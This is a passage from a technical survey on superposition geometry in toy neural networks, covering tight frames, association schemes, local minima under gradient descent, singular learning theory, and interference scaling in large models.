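Even exact saturation does not determine the shape of the arrangement. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to m can be the D_i of a single tight block. For example, three features in a plane can have dimensionalities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4.

Requiring equal lengths removes that freedom, but the frame operator and the D_i still do not determine the arrangement. Replacing a vector with its negative leaves them unchanged but changes which interference the ReLU removes. For example, reversing one vector of a triangle gives three vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The eigenvalue is still 3/2 and every D_i is still 2/3, but two of the three inner products are now positive, so at unit length and zero bias the one-active loss rises from 0 to 1/3.

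The table lists some pairs of arrangements that steps 1 to 5 do not tell apart, along with the Gram matrix entries that distinguish them. All vectors have length 1.

| D_i | Eigenvalue | Expected shape | Look-alike | Difference in the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/2 | Triangle | Vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees | Two inner products are 1/2 instead of −1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | Two digons in a plane | Vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees | No inner product is −1 |
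| 3/8 | 8/3 | Tight square antiprism | Cube | Each corner of the cube has an opposite, at −1 |
| 3/8 | 8/3 | Two tight square antiprisms | ETF of sixteen vectors | Every inner product is ±1/3, so the features form one block |

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge the case of the cube and the antiprism, and note that a tight frame has a unique shape only if it is a simplex. The first row shows that even this needs a condition on signs. Their formal statement about simplices includes one by requiring the Gram matrix to send the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to zero, which means that the vectors of the block add up to zero. The vectors of a triangle meet this condition, but the three vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees do not.

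Blocks with the same eigenvalue cause a different difficulty, because grouping by eigenspace cannot separate them. For example, the sixty features of thirty equal digons share one eigenspace. This happens on the plateau at 1/2, the most conspicuous result of the original experiment. In a trained model, the thirty eigenvalues will differ slightly, but if small leftover overlaps between the digons are as large as those differences, the computed eigenvectors will be mixtures of several digons. Treating near-equal eigenvalues as equal avoids misinterpreting these mixtures, but only the links in step 6 identify the digons.

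### Association schemes

Iverson, Jasper and Mixon (2017) note in *Optimal line packings from finite group actions* that the Gram matrix determines the vectors up to a rotation or reflection. It therefore contains all the information about their arrangement that the spectrum leaves out, and an association scheme is one way to organize that information.

We can sort the ordered pairs of features in a single block into classes by their inner product, with class 0 pairing each feature with itself. For each class r, let A_r be the matrix with a 1 for every pair in the class and a 0 for every other pair. The classes form an association scheme if each product A_r A_s is a linear combination of the class matrices. Equivalently, for any features i and j, the number of features k that are in class r with i and in class s with j depends only on the class of the pair i and j.

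In a triangle, every two different features have the same inner product, so the only matrices are A_0 = I and A_1, which has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The triangle passes because A_1^2 = 2A_0 + A_1. This follows from its symmetry. Iverson and colleagues describe how any group of symmetries that can carry each point to every other sorts the pairs into classes of this kind.

The class matrices of such a block share a set of eigenspaces, called strata. These are subspaces of the feature space, which has one coordinate per feature, not of the hidden space. The Gram matrix of a tight frame is a multiple of a projection, so its only eigenvalues are λ and 0, and each stratum has one or the other. The choice of which strata get λ determines the shape. *Optimal line packings from nonabelian groups* (2016) explains that every such choice gives the Gram matrix of some tight frame.

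| Block | Dimensions of the strata | Strata with eigenvalue λ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1, 2 | The 2 |
| Pentagon | 1, 2, 2 | One of the 2s |
| Cube | 1, 3, 3, 1 | One of the 3s |
| Tight square antiprism | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | One of the 2s and the second 1 |
| Thirty digons | 1, 29, 30 | The 30 |

The cube and the antiprism both have λ = 8/3 on three dimensions and 0 on five, but those three dimensions form one stratum for the cube and two for the antiprism. The antiprism has the same scheme as a regular octagon, because if we number its corners around the vertical axis, alternating between the top and bottom faces, the inner product of two corners depends only on how many steps apart they are. The two-dimensional stratum corresponds to the positions around the axis, and the one-dimensional stratum to the alternation between top and bottom. An antiprism that isn't tight has the same scheme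 but different eigenvalues on the two strata.

Thirty digons also have a scheme, with one class for partners and one for all other pairs. The partner class recovers the blocks that share an eigenvalue.

Some look-alikes fail the test. In any association scheme, every feature has the same number of partners in each class. Among the vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, only one pair has an inner product of −0.71, so two of the vectors have a partner in that class and two have none. The vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees fail for the same reason. For larger blocks, a convenient check from *Construction of k-angle tight frames* (2016) is whether the class matrices commute. If they don't, there is no scheme. If they do, we still have to check that their products are combinations of the class matrices.

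Ivanov and colleagues state their identification theorem too strictly to cover all of these examples. In their statement, a block belongs to a scheme if and only if the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix coincide with the strata. A tight block has at most two eigenspaces, so under a literal reading, simplices would be the only learned shapes that qualify. The proof requires only that the Gram matrix have a single eigenvalue on each stratum, and this weaker condition also covers the pentagon and the antiprism. Applying the theorem also requires a candidate scheme to compare the block with.

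Inner products in a trained model never repeat exactly, so one has to round them to group them into classes before testing for an association scheme. For a shape on the known list, sorting one row of the Gram matrix and comparing it with the expected values is quicker than this test. The test is more useful for a block that matches nothing on the list, particularly in four or more dimensions, where no one can recognize the figure by looking at it.

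## When training stops at a worse arrangement

Six very sparse features in a plane should form a hexagon, because a hexagon has a lower one-active loss than a pentagon with one feature dropped. If a trained model contains a pentagon anyway, the packing theory may have left something out, or training may have stopped short of the best arrangement. Gradient descent changes the weights and biases in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It can therefore stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though a very different one has a lower loss.

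Local minima exist even with two features in one dimension. Tom McGrath's exact solution of that case, published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, shows two separate minima for some combinations of sparsity and importance. Near the point where the best solution changes, the better minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which training reaches it), so that most random starts end at the worse one.

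### Regular polygons as resting points

The best lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues found for polygons in a plane come from a closed formula for the loss on inputs with exactly one active feature. Let feature i have squared length s and a bias b that is zero or negative. If s is larger than −b, the error at the feature's own output is

(1/3) [(1 − s)^2 − 3(1 − s)b + 3b^2 + b^3/s^2 + b^3/s]

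and otherwise it is 1/3, as for a dropped feature. Every other feature whose inner product g with feature i is larger than −b adds a leak of (g + b)^3/(3g). The sum over all features is L_1.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the critical points of this loss, where gradient descent stops. In a regular polygon all the lengths are equal and so are all the biases, which leaves two polynomial equations in two unknowns. These have solutions for polygons with five to eight corners, and the square is a critical point with length 1 and zero bias. They found no solutions for polygons with 9 to 203 corners when the number of corners is not a multiple of 4. They conjecture that a regular polygon with more than eight corners is a critical point if the number of corners is a multiple of 4, and otherwise is not.

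The losses in the table follow from their formulas, assuming the model outputs zero for every dropped feature. The text below explains the last column.

| Stored features | Length | Bias | L_1, six features | L_1, eight features | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 1.333 | not derived |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.412 | 1.079 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.289 | 0.956 | 8.5 |
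| 7 | 1.448 | −0.967 | – | 0.916 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.550 | −1.291 | – | 0.924 | 11.5 |

With eight features, the heptagon does slightly better than the octagon, although it leaves a feature out. So storing every feature is not always best, even when one feature is active at a time. An eighth vector reduces the error of its own feature but pushes the other seven closer together.

The smaller polygons remain critical points when more features are available. Chen and colleagues prove this for every polygon with more than four corners that is a critical point with a negative bias in a model with as many features as corners. In a six-feature model, for example, five features can form a pentagon while the sixth has a zero vector and a negative bias, so its output is always zero. If the sixth vector grows a little, it acquires small inner products with the other five. Their negative biases remove the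 resulting leaks, and the sixth bias removes the leaks in the other direction. Near the pentagon, L_1 is therefore exactly the loss of a five-feature model plus 1/3. If the sixth bias is −0.28 or lower, the sixth vector can point anywhere and have any length up to 0.24 without changing the loss.

The pentagon is a local minimum of the five-feature loss, so it is also a local minimum here. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small batch of examples, but this randomness doesn't move the sixth feature either, because that feature's gradient is zero on every example.

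A dropped feature can instead have a positive bias. The best bias is 1/(2n), the feature's average over the data, and it lowers L_1 by 1/(4n). For the pentagon in a six-feature model, this reduces L_1 from 0.412 to 0.371. The result is another local minimum. Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features in a plane, including such variants and squares in which a large negative bias keeps one or more of the four outputs at zero.

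### The local learning coefficient

The pentagon has a higher loss than the hexagon, but many more settings of the weights and biases produce it. The local learning coefficient λ measures this using the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a small λ means that many nearby settings have almost the same loss.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the region's width in each direction is proportional to √ε, and λ is half the number of parameters. Directions in which the loss stays flat don't count. The six-feature model has 18 parameters, twelve weights and six biases. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions count and λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth vector's two coordinates and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, so λ is 14/2 = 7. If the pentagon's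 sixth bias is positive, varying these three parameters does change the loss, and λ is 8.5, as for the hexagon.

These values matter for Bayesian learning, which doesn't follow a single path through the possible settings. It starts with a probability for every setting, the prior, and updates all of them on N examples to get the posterior. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, approximates the negative logarithm of the posterior probability near a solution as

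N L + λ log N + constant

where L is the average loss per input, here L_1/n. The solution with the lowest total has the most probability. With few examples, the pentagon's extra room can outweigh its higher loss. With many, the first term dominates and the hexagon wins.

For six features, L is 0.0687 for the pentagon and 0.0482 for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues estimated the constants from the prior, which favors short vectors and small biases and so favors the pentagon. Including these constants moves the point where the two totals are equal from about N = 445 to N = 601. When they drew samples from the posterior, the dominant shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, which is close to the prediction given that the formula is strictly valid only as N goes to infinity. They trust the comparison less below 400 examples, where many samples resemble none of the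 known critical points.

### Where gradient descent stops

Chen and colleagues also trained six-feature models by SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favor the hexagon. They started 30 runs from a square with a little noise added, to make changes of shape easier to see. Fewer than ten changed shape. Some went from the square to the pentagon, and others only moved between variants of the square. A second set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at N = 100. In both sets, the loss plateaued at the values of the known critical points and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated λ rose at each drop.

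No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Chen and colleagues say this step may occur with low probability, and the flat region around the pentagon helps explain why they didn't observe it. A model that stays at the pentagon has an L_1 about 43 percent higher than the hexagon's, or 28 percent higher if the sixth bias is positive. None of the runs began from an ordinary random start, so the experiments do not show how often such a start would end at the pentagon.

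The posterior samplers had a similar problem on larger datasets. At N = 4,000, most chains of samples began at a pentagon and rarely left, so the share of hexagons in the results mainly reflected how many chains had started at one.

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever SGD changes from one shape to another, the posterior makes the same change at some number of examples. Their calculations support this for most of the changes they saw and are inconclusive for two. The reverse does not hold, because the posterior changes from pentagon to hexagon and SGD does not. Later papers still treat the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as unproven. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's relation to the stages of SGD training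 conjectural.

A follow-up, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025), tried to predict when the changes happen. Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models and compared the time between changes with the accompanying fall in N L + λ log N. The fitted line sloped upward with one method of detecting changes and downward with a cruder one, so Lakkapragada called the test inconclusive. The fall may be the wrong quantity. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, and a large energy difference between the states does not guarantee a low barrier. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work.

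### Jumps and changes of shape

Larger models also learn in jumps. *Toy Models of Superposition* tracks the feature dimensionalities D_i as one model trains on many identical features, all of which end up in digons. Some features jump from one value of D_i to another and trade places with others. The loss drops suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of still larger models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing reproduced the jumps, and McGrath suggested that they occur when a model moves between minima like the two in his solution.

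A jump can be very small. On the digon plateau of the experiment with 400 features, the model drops 340 of them. If a run forms only 29 digons and gives the last dimension to a single feature, it drops 341, and by a rough calculation its loss on sparse data is only about 0.3 percent higher. The mistake would be hard to see in the loss curve, but a plot of D_i would have one point at 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with three hidden dimensions on six features in two sets of three, with the features in each set always active together. The loss fell in distinct stages, and the arrangement of the features changed shape at each one. The network first learned roughly what a linear model would, and later passed through an antiprism before reaching an octahedron in which every digon joined one feature from each set. An octahedron is itself an antiprism with triangular faces at top and bottom.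 Each set occupied one of those two faces, with its three vectors at right angles to one another. Other runs went straight to the antiprism or formed digons early, and the octahedron seemed to be a strong attractor. Unlike the runs that stayed at a pentagon, these runs passed through poorer arrangements without getting stuck.

A run stopped on a plateau can look finished, which may be part of why Tom Henighan and Chris Olah saw cleaner shapes after longer training. They saw a similar effect from more competing features, which they called "pressure", but investigated it only briefly and did not explain it. Perhaps having many spare features makes it more likely that at least one starts out pointing into each gap. If so, a model with exactly as many features as the predicted shape has corners is a poor place to look for that shape, and adding features that the model will end up ignoring could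 help.

### Restarts

The usual remedy is to train the same model many times from different random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss. If one run reaches the best arrangement with probability q, r independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^r. A 95 percent chance of reaching it at least once takes 29 runs when q is 0.1 and 299 when q is 0.01. Restarts matter most close to a change of shape, because the better minimum can have a small basin there.

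In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each setting for two features in one dimension, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. For some small models with an additional ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 of each and showed only the best. Typical solutions were often similar to the best, but the best had more structure and kept the same configuration over whole ranges of sparsity. When runs end in different shapes, their average can be a shape that no model learned.

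Models with two hidden dimensions are easy to plot but, according to Elhage and colleagues, much harder to optimize than models with three. They had to fit each two-dimensional model several times to get clean results. The reason may be geometric. On a sphere, a vector can go around its neighbour, but on a circle it can change places with it only by passing through the neighbour's direction or by shrinking to get past, and both raise the loss.

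Runs that miss the best arrangement are still useful. If one varies a parameter such as sparsity and plots the final loss of every run, colored by shape, they trace the loss curves of the alternatives. The best shape changes where two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues used such a plot to confirm the point at which two digons replace a pentagon as the best arrangement when one feature becomes rarer than the rest.

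The sum of the D_i can't replace this comparison of losses. In a plane, the square, the pentagon and the hexagon are all tight frames, so the D_i sum to exactly 2 for each, whatever its loss. Ivanov and colleagues hypothesize that tight arrangements are stable under gradient descent. If they are right, a high-loss tight arrangement is as likely to persist as a low-loss one.

The most direct way to test a predicted shape is to start training from it, with suitable lengths and biases. If the shape persists through training and its loss is below that of every random start, the packing theory was right about the best arrangement and the random starts failed to find it. If some random start reaches a lower loss, the prediction was wrong, even if the predicted shape is stable. The losses need to be compared on the same large test set because they can be very close. For eight features in a plane,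 the losses of the heptagon and the octagon differ by less than 1 percent.

A perfect run is unlikely in a model with many dimensions. If each of thirty blocks independently had a 95 percent chance of forming correctly, all thirty would form correctly in only about one run in five. It is more informative to count the blocks that have the predicted shape, then check whether replacing the others with that shape would lower the loss.

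## Large models: from polytopes to near-random directions

When a model stores 10,000 features in 350 dimensions, the feature vectors have to share the whole space, so each one overlaps slightly with nearly all the others. They can't be split into small blocks without much larger overlaps. With about 29 features per dimension, a block in a plane would have to hold 57 vectors only about 6 degrees apart.

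### Interference as noise

For unit vectors, the interference at output i is

z_i = Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j

In a digon, this sum has at most one nonzero term. With fifty active features and small overlaps, it has about fifty small terms, so Guo and colleagues approximate it as normally distributed noise. The bias can cancel the noise's mean, so only its variance matters.

Suppose a model stores r of its n features as vectors of equal length. Their average squared overlap cannot be below (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), the average behind the Welch bound, and tight frames reach that value. If E_r of the stored features are active, the variance of the noise at each output is

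Var(z) = E_r ⟨x^2⟩ (r − m)/(m(r − 1))

where ⟨x^2⟩ is the mean square strength of an active feature. When r is much larger than m, the last factor is close to 1/m, the value for random directions. Storing more features then hardly changes the average overlap, but it still adds noise, because more of the stored features are active at once.

Arrangements with the same interference variance can distribute the interference differently, so variance alone is not always enough to compare them. At two features per dimension, digons have the same total squared overlap as any other tight frame, but a feature receives exactly zero interference unless the other feature in its pair is active. The normal approximation applies to arrangements that spread the overlap over many features.

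The noise adds to the loss at inactive outputs, where its positive tail leaks through the ReLU, and at active outputs, where it distorts the strength. Since inactive features far outnumber active ones, the best bias silences most of the leaks and lies about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations below zero. With strengths uniform between 0 and 2, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the expected loss of one stored feature in a large, sparse model is then about

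(2/3) p^2 (r/m) log(1/p)

### The Persian rug

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied models of this kind, but with a decoder matrix separate from the encoder, so the product of the two matrices takes the place of the Gram matrix. They trained models on identical features and found that this product was more uniform in larger models. In a model with 512 features at a density of 4.5 percent, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01, while the off-diagonal entries looked like noise. In the largest models, with 8,192 features, nearly every output also received the same amount of interference, and a statistical test indicated that no small group of features dominated it.

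Swapping two features in such a model changes individual weights but none of the statistics that determine the loss. Those statistics reduce to the common diagonal value, the common bias and the standard deviation σ of the noise. Training can choose the first two freely. For a diagonal rescaled to 1 and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, Cowsik and colleagues prove that the average noise variance satisfies

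σ^2 ≥ (p/3 − p^2/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature, and the second is the total squared overlap per feature in a tight frame. The Gram matrix of a tight frame of unit vectors reaches the bound.

To test whether anything else matters, they built weights by hand, keeping m randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix and using the shortened columns as representation vectors. These vectors form a tight frame whose Gram matrix has a fractal pattern resembling a Persian rug. After they tuned the diagonal value and the bias, the hand-built model's loss was essentially the same as that of the trained models, whose weights have no such pattern. At this scale, two very different arrangements can perform equally well, whereas for six features in a plane, a pentagon has a clearly higher loss than a hexagon.

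The theory also gives the loss per feature. With very few dimensions per feature, it is about p/3, as if the model had dropped every feature. Once m/n is much larger than p, it falls to the order of p^2 n/m, up to logarithms. Replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately can improve this only by a constant factor. Even a function that always identified the active features could not remove the noise mixed into their strengths. Methods from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, recover the strengths exactly, but they solve an optimization problem for each input.

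### A bound for separate encoders and decoders

The bound on σ suggests that a separate decoder cannot beat the Welch bound. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove this for any linear readout. Let W be the encoder, G the decoder and M = GW, and scale each row of G so that the diagonal entries of M equal 1. Then

Σ_{i≠j} M_ij^2 ≥ n(n − m)/m

M has trace n and rank at most m, and for such a matrix the square of the trace is at most m times the sum of all squared entries. That sum is therefore at least n^2/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of n and dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, n(n − 1), gives the same lower bound on their average square as before, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite this result as the "biorthogonal Welch floor" and note that frame theorists call the quantity it bounds the cross frame potential.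 The scaling is essential because without it, a decoder could make the interference arbitrarily small by shrinking every output.

Borobia and colleagues show that, for a given encoder, the best readout of feature i leaves a squared interference of 1/τ_i − 1, where τ_i is the feature's leverage score. The total interference is lowest when every leverage score equals m/n, which is the only case where the encoder reaches the bound.

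Random directions come very close to this bound. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random codes with between 4.5 and 85 features per dimension, and with the best readout their interference exceeded the bound by at most 0.05 percent. Being close to the bound is therefore no evidence that training found a good arrangement. A simpler code, made of several copies of the same set of perpendicular axes, reaches the bound exactly. All its leverage scores are equal, but no decoder can tell apart features in different copies that share a direction.

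### A loss that falls as 1/m

If the average squared overlap is about 1/m, doubling the width of a model that stores every feature should roughly halve its loss. Liu and colleagues tested this on toy models with 10,240 features, 8 to 1,024 dimensions and an average of one active feature per input. They controlled how many features the models stored by changing the weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. Reversing its sign pulled every vector towards length 1, and the models stored all the features.

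They fitted the loss as a power of m for three ways feature frequency can fall from the most common feature to the rarest. The loss fell as m^(−1.01) for an exponential decline, m^(−1.0) for a power law and m^(−0.89) for a linear decline. With ordinary weight decay, the models stored only about m features, and the loss tracked the total frequency of the features they left out, so it was a power of m only if the frequencies followed a power law.

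Very uneven frequencies change the exponent even when every feature has a vector. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i^α, Liu and colleagues find that the loss falls roughly as m^(−max{1, 2(α − 1)}). They explain the two cases by dividing the features into two groups. The more frequent features, up to about m^2/2 of them, have vectors longer than 1 with a mean squared overlap near the Welch value, so their loss falls as 1/m. The rest have large overlaps and a total frequency proportional to m^(−2(α − 1)), and their loss dominates once α is above about 1.5. Liu and colleagues fitted this rule to their results and did not derive the point where one case changes to the other.

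### From partial to full representation

Liu and colleagues' models stored every feature because of the extra term in training. Guo and colleagues removed that term, so the loss alone determined what was stored. Their main experiment had 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of E = 50 active. In narrow models, the features split into a group with vectors of similar length and a group with vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until it included all of them.

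They count the stored features with the participation ratio, r = (Σ‖w_i‖^2)^2 / Σ‖w_i‖^4, which equals k when k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. This ratio was above m at every width, so the narrow models used superposition too.

The width at which r reaches n follows from the loss per stored feature given above. A dropped feature costs about (4/3)p, so the total loss of a model that stores r features is

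(2/3) p^2 (r^2/m) log(1/p) + (4/3) p (n − r)

This is lowest at r = m/(p log(1/p)), or at n if that is smaller. Since E = np, the model stores everything once m reaches

m* = E log(n/E)

The transition results from a trade-off between the two terms. Storing another feature avoids the loss from dropping it but adds noise to all the others. Because of this noise, the transition occurs at twice the width at which a stored feature and a dropped one contribute equal loss.

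For 10,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives m* ≈ 265. Guo and colleagues treat their trained models as fully represented from 350 dimensions, so this estimate is somewhat low. The formula holds strictly only when E is large and n/E is enormous. It also cannot explain the digon plateau, because m/(p log(1/p)) is never below about 2.7 features per dimension.

At 350 dimensions, digons would store only 700 of the 10,000 features. Dropping the other 9,300 would add about 62 to the loss per input, compared with 67 for storing nothing. For a model that stores all 10,000, evaluating the normal approximation numerically gives a loss of roughly 35. Storing every feature is clearly better than using digons here, but it still loses about half of the signal, so a feature can have a vector of normal length and be recovered badly.

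Below the transition, the loss grows in proportion to E and depends only weakly on the width. Well above it, the total loss is about (2/3)(E^2/m) log(n/E). This agrees with the 1/m scaling that Liu and colleagues found and, up to the logarithm, with the scaling that Cowsik and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues found a loss proportional to E rather than E^2, but they varied E only between 1 and about 7.5. With so few active features, leaks from a lone feature may still make up much of the loss.

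Restarts matter less at this scale than in two dimensions. Guo and colleagues repeated some settings with ten random seeds, and the losses differed too little to show on a plot.

### Unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others, with p_i proportional to 1/i^ε. Narrow models mostly stored the frequent features and dropped the rare ones. For the same average number of active features, a larger ε lowered the loss. It also moved the transition to greater widths, because the rarest features are worth storing only when there is little noise.

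The formula for the loss above the transition does not predict that reduction, since it depends only on the average frequency. It assumes all features share the space equally, but in the trained models they did not. More frequent features had higher leverage scores and so received less noise. They needed less filtering, and had shorter vectors and less negative biases. A calculation for small differences in frequency gives the right direction for all three effects but overestimates their size. At ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature is about five times as frequent as the average, well outside the range where that calculation applies.

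Liu and colleagues report the opposite relation between frequency and length, with the most frequent features most likely to have vectors longer than 1. Their training pulled every vector towards length 1, including those of rare features that the loss alone might have shrunk, and their feature frequencies often fell off much more steeply. Either difference could explain the opposite result, but neither group tested this.

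The transition disappears when frequencies are too uneven. Up to ε of about 1, one can still separate stored features from dropped ones. At ε = 2, length falls smoothly with rank even in narrow models, so no natural threshold separates the two.

### Guarantees for recovery

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many active features a model can tell apart, which a low average loss does not show. Their features are either 0 or 1, and they count an input as recovered if the active features, and no others, have positive outputs.

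Their first theorem concerns random inputs. For unit vectors, they choose the bias so that the value entering the ReLU at output i is

x_i − 1/2 + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)(x_j − p)

The output is correct whenever the sum is smaller than 1/2 in size. In a tight frame, the variance of the sum is at most E/m. All n outputs have to be correct together, which brings in a logarithm of n. With coherence μ, recovery succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

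E ≤ m [1/(8 log(2n/δ)) − μ/6]

If the coherence is much smaller than 1/log n, the model can therefore handle an average number of active features of order m/log n.

The second kind of guarantee covers every input with at most k active features, even when all the overlaps reinforce one another. In that worst case, an inactive output receives the sum of the k largest positive inner products between its vector and the others, and an active output is reduced by the k − 1 most negative ones. A bias that separates the two cases exists exactly when, for every vector, the magnitudes of these inner products sum to less than 1. Since typical overlaps are about 1/√m, k can be at most of order √m.

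Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that an ETF with more than m + 1 vectors recovers every input with up to ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋ active features, and that this limit is exact. A simplex of m + 1 vectors does better, recovering every input with up to m active features, because no two distinct vectors in it have a positive inner product.

The order of growth is a poor guide to models of moderate size. If 10,000 features shared 1,000 dimensions and every overlap were at the Welch bound, about 0.03, the first theorem would guarantee a 95 percent chance of recovery for an average of only 4.7 active features, while the worst-case formula would guarantee recovery of any 17. With ten features per dimension, the average-case guarantee becomes the stronger one only at about 6,500 dimensions.

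### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

An ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions exists, and its coherence is exactly 1/7. It recovers every input with up to three active features, because the inner products in the recovery condition then add up to at most 5/7, and the condition requires a sum below 1. With four active features, the sum can reach 1, so the condition fails.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless show an input with six active features that this ETF recovers, using a threshold of 6/7 (a bias of −6/7). Six overlaps of ±1/7 add up to at most 6/7, so no inactive output can exceed the threshold. An active output starts at 1 and gains or loses 1/7 for each of the five other active features, so it exceeds 6/7 only if at least three of those five overlaps are positive. Recovery requires this for all six active features.

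Most inputs do not meet this condition. The vectors of their ETF sum to zero, so each has a positive inner product with 21 of the others and a negative one with 28. If the signs within a random group of six were independent, only about 2 percent of six-feature inputs would meet the condition. A slightly lower threshold would raise the share, but it would stay well under a quarter.

Twenty-five digons hold the same number of features in the same space. They guarantee recovery of only one active feature, because the two features in a digon cancel when both are active. Recovery fails only for inputs that contain such a pair, so it succeeds for 94 percent of inputs with three active features and 71 percent with six. The digons therefore do far better than the ETF on typical six-feature inputs, although the ETF is much better in the worst case. Training minimizes average loss, which is another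 reason to expect digons in models with few features per dimension.

### What an exact ETF gains over random directions

For n features in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m for random directions and lower by a fraction of about m/n for an ETF. With 10,000 features, the reduction is 3.5 percent in 350 dimensions and 10 percent in 1,000. But any tight frame of n unit vectors has the same average as an ETF, and such frames exist whenever n is at least m. No real ETF of 10,000 vectors exists in either 350 or 1,000 dimensions, because both cases fail the integer conditions.

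Trained models achieve the gain without an ETF. When Guo and colleagues made all vectors share one length and trained only that length, the directions and the biases, the variance of the inner products reached the theoretical minimum. They also trained models with fixed random directions, adjusting only one length and one bias shared by all features. The loss curve followed the same trend with width and bent at a similar point.

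Exact recovery of the active features is a stricter test. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a single threshold layer that reads a random code needs about 18k log k dimensions to recover k active features out of k^4. For ten active features among 10,000, that is about 414 dimensions. A tight frame has about 4 percent less noise at that width, so it should need only slightly fewer dimensions. The formula of Guo and colleagues gives about 69 dimensions for full representation of the same features. Between about 69 and 414 dimensions, then, a model stores every feature, but a single threshold layer cannot reliably identify the active ones.

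An ETF gains more over random directions in the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that random directions with normally distributed entries guarantee on the order of √(m/log n) active features, against √m for ETFs. In the example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, random directions would almost never guarantee more than one active feature, while the ETF guarantees three.

How closely trained vectors resemble an ETF may depend on how many features are active. When one feature was active on average, Liu and colleagues found that the absolute overlaps of the longer vectors usually varied much less than those of random vectors, especially when feature frequencies were similar. This is consistent with the one-active loss, where a bias can remove all interference with less added loss if no overlap is much larger than the rest. When ten features were active on average, Guo and colleagues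 found nearly normal interference in narrow models. In wider models the interference was skewed, with a thinner tail on the positive side, where noise can exceed the bias. The signs of the overlaps therefore have some effect, though it fades as m/n approaches zero. Large ETFs have nearly balanced signs, so at moderate widths an exact ETF might do slightly worse than the trained arrangement.

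## Features of unequal importance or frequency

Most of the predictions so far are for interchangeable features, so it doesn't matter which feature occupies which corner of a shape. When features differ in importance or frequency, some may get a dimension of their own while others share one or are not represented at all. Two features in one dimension are enough to show this.

### Two features in one dimension

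Let both features have density p, and let the first have importance 1 and the extra feature importance r ≤ 1. The model can store both as a digon with weights +1 and −1 and no bias, or it can store only the first.

The digon makes errors only when both features are active, and each squared error then averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p^2 (1 + r)/6. If the model drops the extra feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average, p/2. This leaves r times the feature's variance, or r(p/3 − p^2/4). The digon has the lower loss when

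p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

For two equally important features, storing both as a digon is better than storing only one when the density is below 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the density has to be below 0.16. On very sparse data, the condition is roughly r > p/2, where r is the second feature's importance relative to the first and p is the density. At a density of 0.05, a second feature with only 3 percent of the first one's importance is therefore worth storing.

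*Toy Models of Superposition* contains two phase diagrams for models with two features and one hidden dimension. One is calculated and the other comes from trained models. The importance of the extra feature ranges from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 down to 0.01. The calculated diagram compares the losses of three sets of weights: (1, 0), which ignores the extra feature; (0, 1), which represents only the extra feature; and (1, −1), which represents both features in the same dimension. Both diagrams have a region for each of these solutions. At a boundary in the calculated diagram, the loss curves of two solutions cross, so the best weights jump from one solution to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The trained diagram is less sharp near the triple point, where the three regions meet.

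McGrath's exact solution in *Toy Models of Superposition* explains part of the blur. The best weights are often not exactly 0, 1 or −1, and in places they move smoothly as the sparsity changes. For a digon on sparse data, expanding the loss around unit weights gives the lengths to first order in p:

- important feature: 1 + p(2 − r)/16
- extra feature: 1 − p(1 − 2r)/(16r)

A longer vector strengthens a feature's own output but damages its partner's output more. When r is below 1/2, the damage to the important partner outweighs the gain, and the extra feature's vector shrinks. The shifts are small, with lengths of 1.006 and 0.975 at a density of 0.05 and r = 0.1.

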